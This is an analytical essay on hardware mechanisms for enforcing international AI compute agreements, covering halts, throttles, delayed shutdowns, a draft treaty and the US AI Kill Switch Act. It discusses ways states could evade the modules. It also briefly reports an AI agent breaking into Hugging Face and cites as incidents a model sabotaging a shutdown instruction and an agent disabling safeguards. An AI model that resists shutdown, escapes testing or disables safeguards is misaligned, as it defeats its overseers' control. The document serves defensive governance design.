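Under an enforced ruleset, a state that wanted to cheat would first have to find a way around its own modules, probably by working in secret for a long time. If it succeeded, its rival would still be bound by the rules. The cheating state could refuse to sign any change to them, so the rival would have to develop its own way around the modules while the cheating state moved ahead.

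The damage from this one-sided circumvention would depend on the method. Opening enclosures one at a time is slow, so the cheater's lead would grow gradually. A firmware flaw could free a very large number of accelerators at once, and Aarne and Petrie find it difficult to rule out such a flaw. They think this possibility alone might keep states from signing.

The response that supports verification also avoids the problem snapback had, because a state with its own accelerators can respond to a violation by using them, without a Security Council vote or customs enforcement by other countries. That makes the threat more believable than sanctions, at least between the two leading blocs. A country with few accelerators could not respond this way and would still need allies.

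In Iklé's terms, though, this response only restores the competition that existed before the agreement. It deters in Aarne and Petrie's model because they assume the competition is dangerous, so both sides lose by returning to it. A government that thought the danger exaggerated would see little punishment in returning to it. For a minor violation, the injured state might also decide that restarting the race would hurt it more than ignoring the violation. Their model excludes such cases because any detected defection ends the agreement.

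### The case for stopping the accelerators anyway

An automatic shutdown has an obvious advantage that the inequality leaves out, which is that the attempt may fail. Suppose a way around the modules works with probability *s*, and that success gives the cheat a 90% chance of winning the race. With the other values unchanged, a successful breakout is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.215. What the attempt is worth on average then depends on what happens to a cheat whose accelerators halt:

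| After a failed attempt | Value of failing | Attempt pays if its chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement resumes without a penalty | 1 | 0% |
| The agreement resumes with a small penalty | 0.95 | 19% |
| The agreement collapses into an even race | 0.675 | 60% |

The first row is Iklé's objection to restorative measures, applied to a chip. However good the enclosure, a halt does not deter a cheat who loses nothing by failing and would gain by succeeding. It may still prevent the violation, but a cheat with a 10% chance of success on each of ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Even a modest penalty for failure makes trying considerably less attractive, so an agreement with automatic shutdown needs people who will punish failed attempts almost as much as a report-only agreement needs people who will punish successful ones.

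With the same numbers, defecting under verification with quick detection was worth 0.74. Automatic shutdown would deter cheating better only if it made an attempt worth less than that. If a failed attempt led to an even race, the modules would have to defeat more than seven in eight attempts. That might be feasible against physical tampering with a whole fleet, but nobody can yet say whether it is feasible against a state searching for a software flaw.

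Another reply is that modules that enforce rules would slow the collapse of an agreement if deterrence failed. Verification alone leaves both sides with large numbers of unrestricted accelerators, which they could turn to forbidden work the same day. Aarne and Petrie call this a compute overhang and expect the resulting race to be extremely rapid and dangerous. With enforcing modules, no government could leave just by deciding to. A state able to make its own chips could still leave by building accelerators without modules, but others would have time to notice and respond.

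Aarne and Petrie observe that the extra danger might discourage defection. In the main example, raising the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 20% would raise the limit on *P(W|D)* from 0.74 to 0.83. As in nuclear deterrence, the agreement becomes more stable because its failure would be worse. Whether that is a good trade depends on how likely failure remains. The inequality doesn't give that likelihood, because it shows only which choice a rational government would make, and a government might misjudge its chances or take a gamble it should refuse.

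Resuming one's own work after a rival cheats limits the rival's lead, but if the danger is that a forbidden training run will produce a system nobody can control, a second run elsewhere adds to it. The response to that kind of violation has to stop the run before it finishes, whether through diplomacy, sabotage or a halt in the hardware.

### How long the other side has

The choice between the two deterrents therefore depends largely on timing. Reports may be enough if, after somebody opens an enclosure or breaks a rule, the other parties can notice, decide and act before the accelerators have produced something useful to the cheater.

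*Anti Tempering in a data center you control provides very different tradeoffs*, an online post, considers accelerators kept in something like a military base. It assumes that a thief would need months to put stolen GPUs to good use, by which time a war could have started. Under that assumption, the enclosure does not have to hold reliably, and engineers can open it for repairs, but it becomes essential to notice a breach and respond seriously. The post asks whether the stakeholders would be "on board", which is the same question Iklé raised.

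Months may be realistic for a thief, who has to move the accelerators, install them and find electricity. An owner whose accelerators are already running in a data centre could be much quicker. Meta's Llama 3 records, which cover about 21 million accelerator-hours, give a convenient unit for comparison:

| How the owner gets 21 million accelerator-hours | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Uses 100,000 accelerators openly under a report-only agreement | 9 days |
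| Opens 1,000 enclosures a day and puts each accelerator to work at once | 42 days |
| Uses a software flaw to free 100,000 accelerators from enforced rules | 9 days |

These times leave out preparation, and the middle row assumes that the training job can grow as more accelerators become available. They still show that even an imperfect enclosure can slow an owner down. If the modules enforce the rules, an owner who has to open them physically needs more than four times as long as one whose modules only report. That extra delay disappears if the owner finds a software flaw.

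Past responses between states look slow compared with these figures. Snapback took effect 30 days after the decision to start it, and North Korea's case took 53 days to reach the Security Council. Both would have come after the 9-day run ended. Governments could act faster if they agreed on the response beforehand, or if each could respond alone.

Some violations would take far less than nine days. For example, a government might run a dangerous model it already had, without training a new one. Aarne and Petrie accept that enforced rules would be more stable than verification if a short burst of forbidden work could cause a catastrophe or give one side a decisive advantage. With nearly real-time verification, the burst would have to succeed within perhaps a few hours, which they did not find particularly plausible in April 2025. That judgement depends on what AI systems can do in that time,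 so the parties would need to revisit it as the systems improve.

Slower violations matter because they give the violator a head start. Suppose the first defector's chance of winning is 50% plus three percentage points for each week of head start. In the main example, it reaches the 0.74 limit after about eight weeks. Now suppose a violation goes unnoticed for four weeks. Under verification, the other side resumes work as soon as it finds out, so *P(W|D)* is 0.62 and cheating is not worthwhile. Under enforced rules, the other side may need six more weeks to free its accelerators. That would extend the head start to ten weeks and raise *P(W|D)* to 0.80, making cheating worthwhile.

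If AI progressed so fast that each week added ten points, the limit would be reached after 17 days. The same four unnoticed weeks would then make cheating worthwhile under verification too, even if the response came as soon as someone raised the alarm.

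## What responses lie between a log entry and a dead chip?

A module has options between recording an event and shutting everything down, such as stopping one rack for an hour or running the accelerators at a fifth of their speed while people investigate. Milder responses matter because most alarms will probably be false. An agreement could survive hundreds of false alarms that each cost a few dollars, but not many that each close a data centre.

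### How likely must tampering be to justify a halt?

Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real. If it is false, halting the accelerators costs *C*. If it is real, halting them avoids a loss *B*, the extra harm they would do if they kept running until people had read a report and acted on it. On average, a halt therefore costs (1 − *p*)*C* and saves *pB*. It is worthwhile when the saving is larger, which works out as

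*p* > *C*/(*C* + *B*)

Nobody has measured *C* or *B*, but suppose for illustration that *C* is 1 and *B* is 99. The threshold is then 1/100, or 1%. In the earlier fleet of individually sealed accelerators, about 0.1% of alarms were real. Halting on such an alarm would lose about 1 on average and gain about 0.1, so the module should send a report and leave the accelerators running.

If a short, reversible halt costs only 0.05 and still avoids the whole loss, the threshold falls to 0.05/99.05, or about 0.05%. The same alarm then justifies a halt, because the average saving of 0.1 is twice the average cost.

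A short halt avoids the whole loss only if people find out what happened before it ends, and extend it if the alarm was real. If they fail to do so for half of the real alarms, *B* is effectively halved, the threshold rises to 0.1%, and the advantage disappears. A one-hour halt is therefore of little use in a data centre that investigators cannot reach, in person or remotely, within the hour.

The same rule shows how large the avoided loss must be to justify a particular response. The costs below use the earlier prices of $3 per accelerator-hour and $40,000 per accelerator, and leave out the cost of restarting jobs:

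| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Avoided loss needed if *p* = 0.1% | Avoided loss needed if *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt one accelerator for a day | $72 | $72,000 | $650 |
| Halt a rack of 72 for a day | $5,184 | $5.2 million | $47,000 |
| Destroy one accelerator | $40,000 | $40 million | $360,000 |
| Halt a site of 100,000 for an hour | $300,000 | $300 million | $2.7 million |
| Halt a site of 100,000 for a day | $7.2 million | $7.2 billion | $65 million |

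A fair assessment compares permanent disablement with a temporary halt rather than with doing nothing. If a day's halt already avoids most of the loss, destroying the accelerator avoids only the remaining loss and adds almost $40,000 to the cost of a mistake.

Governments that agree about the sensors may still disagree about *B*. One that expects a forbidden training run to end in catastrophe might put *B* at a million times *C*, and would halt on an alarm with a one-in-a-million chance of being real. Another might put *B* at ten times *C*, and would halt only if the alarm had at least a 9% chance of being real. Better sensors would not settle that disagreement, so the governments would have to negotiate the threshold.

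### Saving the job and isolating one device

A module that doesn't have to act within milliseconds can let the accelerators save their work first. For a job on 100,000 accelerators that already saves checkpoints every ten minutes, this avoids only about $25,000 of repeated work. Saving matters more for jobs without regular checkpoints, such as a scientific simulation that has been running for a week.

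Letting a job finish makes sense only if the job is short. A hospital's software might need a few seconds to read a scan, but a training run can last for months, so the module would need a time limit. A cheat could also copy a saved checkpoint and continue the training on hidden accelerators. The module could prevent this by encrypting the checkpoint with a key that the owner cannot use alone. The encrypted checkpoint would also preserve evidence of what the accelerators were doing.

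Isolating one accelerator can cost far more than the accelerator's own idle time. If it belongs to a synchronous job on 100,000 others, removing it interrupts them too. Even in a cluster divided into replicas, that stall costs $15,000, about 200 times the $72 lost when the isolated accelerator sits idle for a day.

The module can avoid most of that loss by waiting to isolate its accelerator until a fault next stops the job, which then has to restart anyway. Ordinary faults already stop a job of this size between 29 and 80 times a day, so the wait would be 18 to 50 minutes on average. Waiting would suit a missing heartbeat or a suspected rule violation, but it would be reckless after a broken seal, because an intruder may be minutes away from reaching the accelerator's memory.

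### A halt that people can call off

In a delayed halt, the alarm starts a countdown. The accelerators keep working until the countdown ends, then stop unless people named in the agreement cancel the halt.

This also reduces the loss from false alarms. Suppose the full halt causes a loss of 1, as before, but the named people recognise and call off 95% of false alarms in time. The average loss from a false alarm falls to 0.05. If the delay lets a real intruder do 5% of the damage, the halt still avoids a loss of 94, and the threshold is again about 0.05%.

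The calculation assumes that the people who can cancel an alarm pay attention to each one. If nearly every alarm is false, they may get into the habit of cancelling all of them. If they mistakenly cancelled half of the real ones, the threshold would double to about 0.11%, and an alarm with a 0.1% chance of being real would no longer justify starting the countdown.

The harm a delay allows depends on what the intruder wants. In two hours, 100,000 accelerators perform 200,000 accelerator-hours of work, about 1% of the total Meta recorded for Llama 3. That would hardly advance a forbidden training run. But over a link that carries 100 gigabits a second, an intruder could copy out a one-terabyte model in 80 seconds. The module therefore needs to limit outgoing data as soon as a countdown starts.

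### Slowing the work or limiting it

Throttling slows the accelerator without shutting it down. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) designed four throttles that limit how fast data reaches a GPU's arithmetic units. Three act on the L2 cache, a fast memory that all the chip's cores share, and the fourth acts on a smaller memory inside each core.

They tested the designs in a detailed software simulation of Nvidia's A100, using the matrix multiplications that dominate the running of language models. This work has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the user's whole prompt at once, and in decode it produces the answer one token at a time. When Ma and Forzani cut each resource to an eighth of its normal level, or made the cache respond eight times more slowly, performance fell as follows:

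| Throttle | How it works | Fall in prefill speed | Fall in decode speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | Keeps new data out of part of the cache | 80% | 3% |
| Slower L2 cache | Holds each request for extra clock cycles | 3% | 80% |
| Lower L2 output | Spaces out the cache's responses | 66% | 19% |
| Fewer memory ports in each core | Limits how many memory banks a core can use at once | 63% | 17% |

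Slowing the connections between the chip's parts had a stronger effect on prefill, at 87%, but Ma and Forzani preferred methods that interfere less with other work. They ran six ordinary GPU programs for tasks such as scientific computing and graphics. The four throttles slowed most of these programs far less than they slowed the language model, while switching off cores slowed nearly everything.

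Each throttle also needs at most about 10,000 extra one-bit storage cells, which is negligible on a GPU, and can change its setting in a single clock cycle. The simulated chip then took up to 80,000 cycles to settle at its new speed. Ma and Forzani convert this to about 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's clock rate of 1,410 megahertz it is about 57 microseconds.

These results come from simulations of running models, and Ma and Forzani did not test training. Training also relies on large matrix multiplications, so the prefill results are probably the better guide to it. If training slowed by 80%, 100,000 accelerators would need 44 days instead of nine to match the Llama 3 records. That would give governments much more time to respond, but an owner with 500,000 accelerators could offset the slowdown by using them all.

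Throttling does not automatically lower the threshold for acting. If it removes 80% of an accelerator's output, the harm from a false alarm (*C*) and the loss prevented by a real one (*B*) are both about 80% of what they would be under a halt, so the threshold *C*/(*C* + *B*) stays about the same. Throttling is better than a halt when lawful users lose less from being slowed than a cheat does. For example, a hospital might tolerate a scan that takes ten seconds instead of two, while a state racing to finish a model before its rivals might not tolerate a delay of weeks.

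The throttles would have to be built into the chip from the start. Ma and Forzani worry mainly about an AI agent with wide access to the computer it runs on, rather than a state that wants to break a treaty. Such an agent might disable software safeguards but could not reach a circuit with no software controls. They also consider a human attacker who can handle the chip, but assume this attacker cannot alter its circuits. A signed message from outside could activate the throttles, but someone would still have to stop the owner from blocking the message.

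Restricting an accelerator to small permitted workloads, as the flexHEG baseline ruleset does, limits what it can do rather than how fast it runs. This fallback suits accelerators whose enclosures are intact. A module inside a broken enclosure can't be relied on to enforce any limit, so the rack that set off the alarm needs a complete halt, even if neighbouring racks need only the fallback.

### Powering off what nobody can verify

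*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes several of these measures. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models, so inspectors would need to know whether a cluster was running a model or training one.

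*Article VII* of the draft treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a 2025 book on superintelligence, would have an international agency continuously monitor declared clusters, using inspectors, cameras, power measurements, retrofitted modules and reruns of declared work. The agency could also restrict the chips' speed, their numerical precision or the connections between them, to make training easier to distinguish from permitted use. A low limit on the connections, for instance, would hinder a large training job but might hardly affect a model that fits on a few accelerators.

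If the agency decides it still cannot be sure what some hardware is doing, the owner must power it off. Inspectors or approved devices then keep checking that it stays off.

Under this rule, the agency doesn't have to decide whether a failed check means that someone cheated, which is the hardest question in a report-only system. Its inability to verify the hardware is reason enough for a halt. In terms of the halting rule, under the draft even a very low probability of cheating is grounds for a halt. This is easier to defend when the owner can switch the hardware back on afterwards.

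Checking that accelerators are off is also much easier than checking what they are computing. If 1,000 of the 100,000 at a site secretly kept running at 1,200 watts each, they would draw 1.2 megawatts, which would stand out at a site that should be using almost no power. The check would reveal nothing about the owner's models. Inspectors would still have to confirm that nobody had moved the accelerators to another building.

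Koopmanschap and Barten think such a regime can work even with imperfect monitoring because the accelerators can be powered off. Once a state has moved its accelerators into monitored facilities, the operator can cut power to a whole facility from a single point, with a complete shutdown as a last resort. They want better monitoring mainly so that permitted work can continue, which would make governments more willing to join. The single point of control is convenient for inspectors but would also be an obvious target for sabotage.

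The article leaves much to the agency's judgement. It sets no deadline for powering hardware off, no test for switching it back on, and no rules for essential services in the meantime. The agency would vary its approach according to how likely a cluster is to do AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. A military cluster might therefore get gentler treatment, and its government would certainly ask for it.

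### Proportionate orders under the AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a U.S. bill, deals with AI models rather than chips. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026. It would apply to any AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if a company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

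A print of the bill from ten days before its introduction would require the company to be able to stop the model from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring graduated measures, including slowing the model, reducing its computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. Anadolu Agency lists reduced computing power among the abilities companies would have to maintain, but under the print, the department would only have to consider requiring it.

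Under the bill, an official triggers the response, rather than a sensor or circuit. The Secretary of Homeland Security must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a serious incident has occurred. Such incidents include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The Secretary of Homeland Security may then order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", which the company's own staff carry out.

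The company must preserve the model and its operating records, tell users how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied, which officials then check. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force during the review. If the Secretary doesn't decide within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to court. Defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day, about 15 times the average daily revenue of a company that just meets the $500 million revenue threshold.

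This arrangement guards well against false alarms because several officials examine the evidence before anything stops. But the power to give emergency orders begins only after an incident, which could be too late for the kind of harm that automatic shutdown is meant to prevent. The arrangement also depends on courts and fines, which the United States can use against a company in California but not against a Chinese ministry that ignores an order.

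The bill might not have covered even the incident that prompted it. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began during an internal test with an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to others and incidents that occur outside structured testing.

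An episode a month earlier shows why companies need to prepare partial measures in advance. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce barred foreign nationals from using two models made by Anthropic, another AI company. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the restriction later that month.

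In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, Broadband Breakfast reported. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January 2027. Eastland reported that three measures had been cleared for the defence package, all about chips or chipmaking equipment, and this bill was not among them. If it doesn't pass in time, Lieu will have to reintroduce it. His position will be stronger by then, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post and, as *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports, the party won majorities in both chambers in the midterm elections.

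### One incident, from the first seal to the lost heartbeat

An agreement could combine several of these responses. Suppose a hall contains 100 sealed racks of 72 accelerators each. The host state, a rival bloc and an international inspection agency share responsibility for it. Each has an officer on duty, and any two officers can cancel a halt. The rules, times and probabilities below are invented to show how such a policy might work.

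At 02:10 the seal on one rack breaks. The rack's module automatically erases its signing key, sends an alarm it signed in advance, and cuts the rack's power. The operator moves the job to a spare rack, and the agency has to send an inspector before the end of the day.

In the earlier fleet, sealed racks produced about 32 false alarms a year, so with one real break-in a year, about 3% of alarms would be real. Halting a rack for a day costs $5,184, so halting after every alarm is worthwhile if it avoids a loss of more than about $170,000 in each real break-in. A day's computing on 72 accelerators isn't worth that much, but a stolen copy of an advanced model could be worth far more.

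A rival with an agent among the hall's contractors could trigger this halt at will. Causing $5,000 of idle time would hardly justify the risk, but the rival could also time how long the inspector took to arrive, which would be more useful to it.

At 02:50 the seal on the neighbouring rack breaks. A leaking coolant pipe could easily cause both alarms, though two unrelated false alarms so close together would be extremely unlikely. Suppose 5% of false alarms have a cause that soon sets off a second alarm nearby, and half of intruders go on to open a second rack. The second alarm is then ten times as likely after a real break-in as after a false alarm, which raises the probability of tampering from 3% to about 24%.

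The second rack's module cuts its power too. The hall's control system then automatically starts a two-hour countdown to halting the other 98 racks and limits the hall's outgoing data to 100 megabits a second. Users still receive written answers, but copying a one-terabyte model out of the hall would take 22 hours. The three duty officers must then decide whether to cancel the halt. If temperature readings show that the surrounding racks grew hot before the seals broke, the host and the agency could agree to cancel it.

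A rival that had arranged both alarms would want the countdown to continue, but it could not stop the other two officers from cancelling it. A cheating host could not cancel the countdown alone. The agency's officer has the deciding vote whenever the host and the rival disagree, so both have reason to bribe or threaten that officer. The agency could make this harder by choosing the officer at random for each shift.

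At 03:30 a third rack stops sending heartbeats, although its seal has not reported a break. The first two racks have been silent since they lost their keys, so only the third rack's silence is new evidence. An intruder may have cut its cable, or the leak may have reached its network card. If the silence is three times as likely after a break-in as after a leak, the probability of tampering rises to about 48%.

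As the evidence accumulates, a wider halt becomes easier to justify:

| Evidence so far | Probability of tampering | Avoided loss needed to halt one rack for a day | Avoided loss needed to halt the hall for a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One broken seal | 3% | $170,000 | $17 million |
| Two broken seals | 24% | $17,000 | $1.7 million |
| Two broken seals and a lost heartbeat | 48% | $5,500 | $550,000 |

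After the third event, the officers can't cancel the halt from their desks until the agency's inspector has examined the three racks. If that hasn't happened by 04:50, the silent rack loses power and the other 97 fall back to small permitted workloads, with each rack working alone. The hospital's software keeps running. Only the governments can extend the halt to other halls, because three racks provide little evidence about the rest of the country.

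A rival could reach this point by breaking two seals and cutting one cable. It might also cut the link that carries the officers' votes, and the hall would then fall back when the countdown ended. Letting the hall run whenever the link failed would be worse, because a cheating host could then escape the halt by cutting the link. A separate radio or satellite link would make it harder for either of them to block the votes.

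An intruder who knew the rules might avoid triggering the countdown. If it starts only when two seals break within a day, the intruder could open one rack every 25 hours. Each rack would lose power, but the intruder could carry off the accelerators before anyone came. The inspector therefore has to arrive well within a day of the first alarm, or the countdown rule has to cover seals broken more than a day apart.

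The parties also need a rule for ending the halt. Under the American bill, a company's request fails if the Secretary does not answer it. Between rivals, such a rule would let one party keep the hall restricted by doing nothing. It would be safer for the restriction on the other 97 racks to lapse after three days unless two of the three parties voted to extend it. The three suspect racks would stay off until the agency had verified them, as in the draft treaty. A saboteur who had not corrupted an officer could then deprive the host of at most three days of the hall's large-scale work, worth about $1.6 million.
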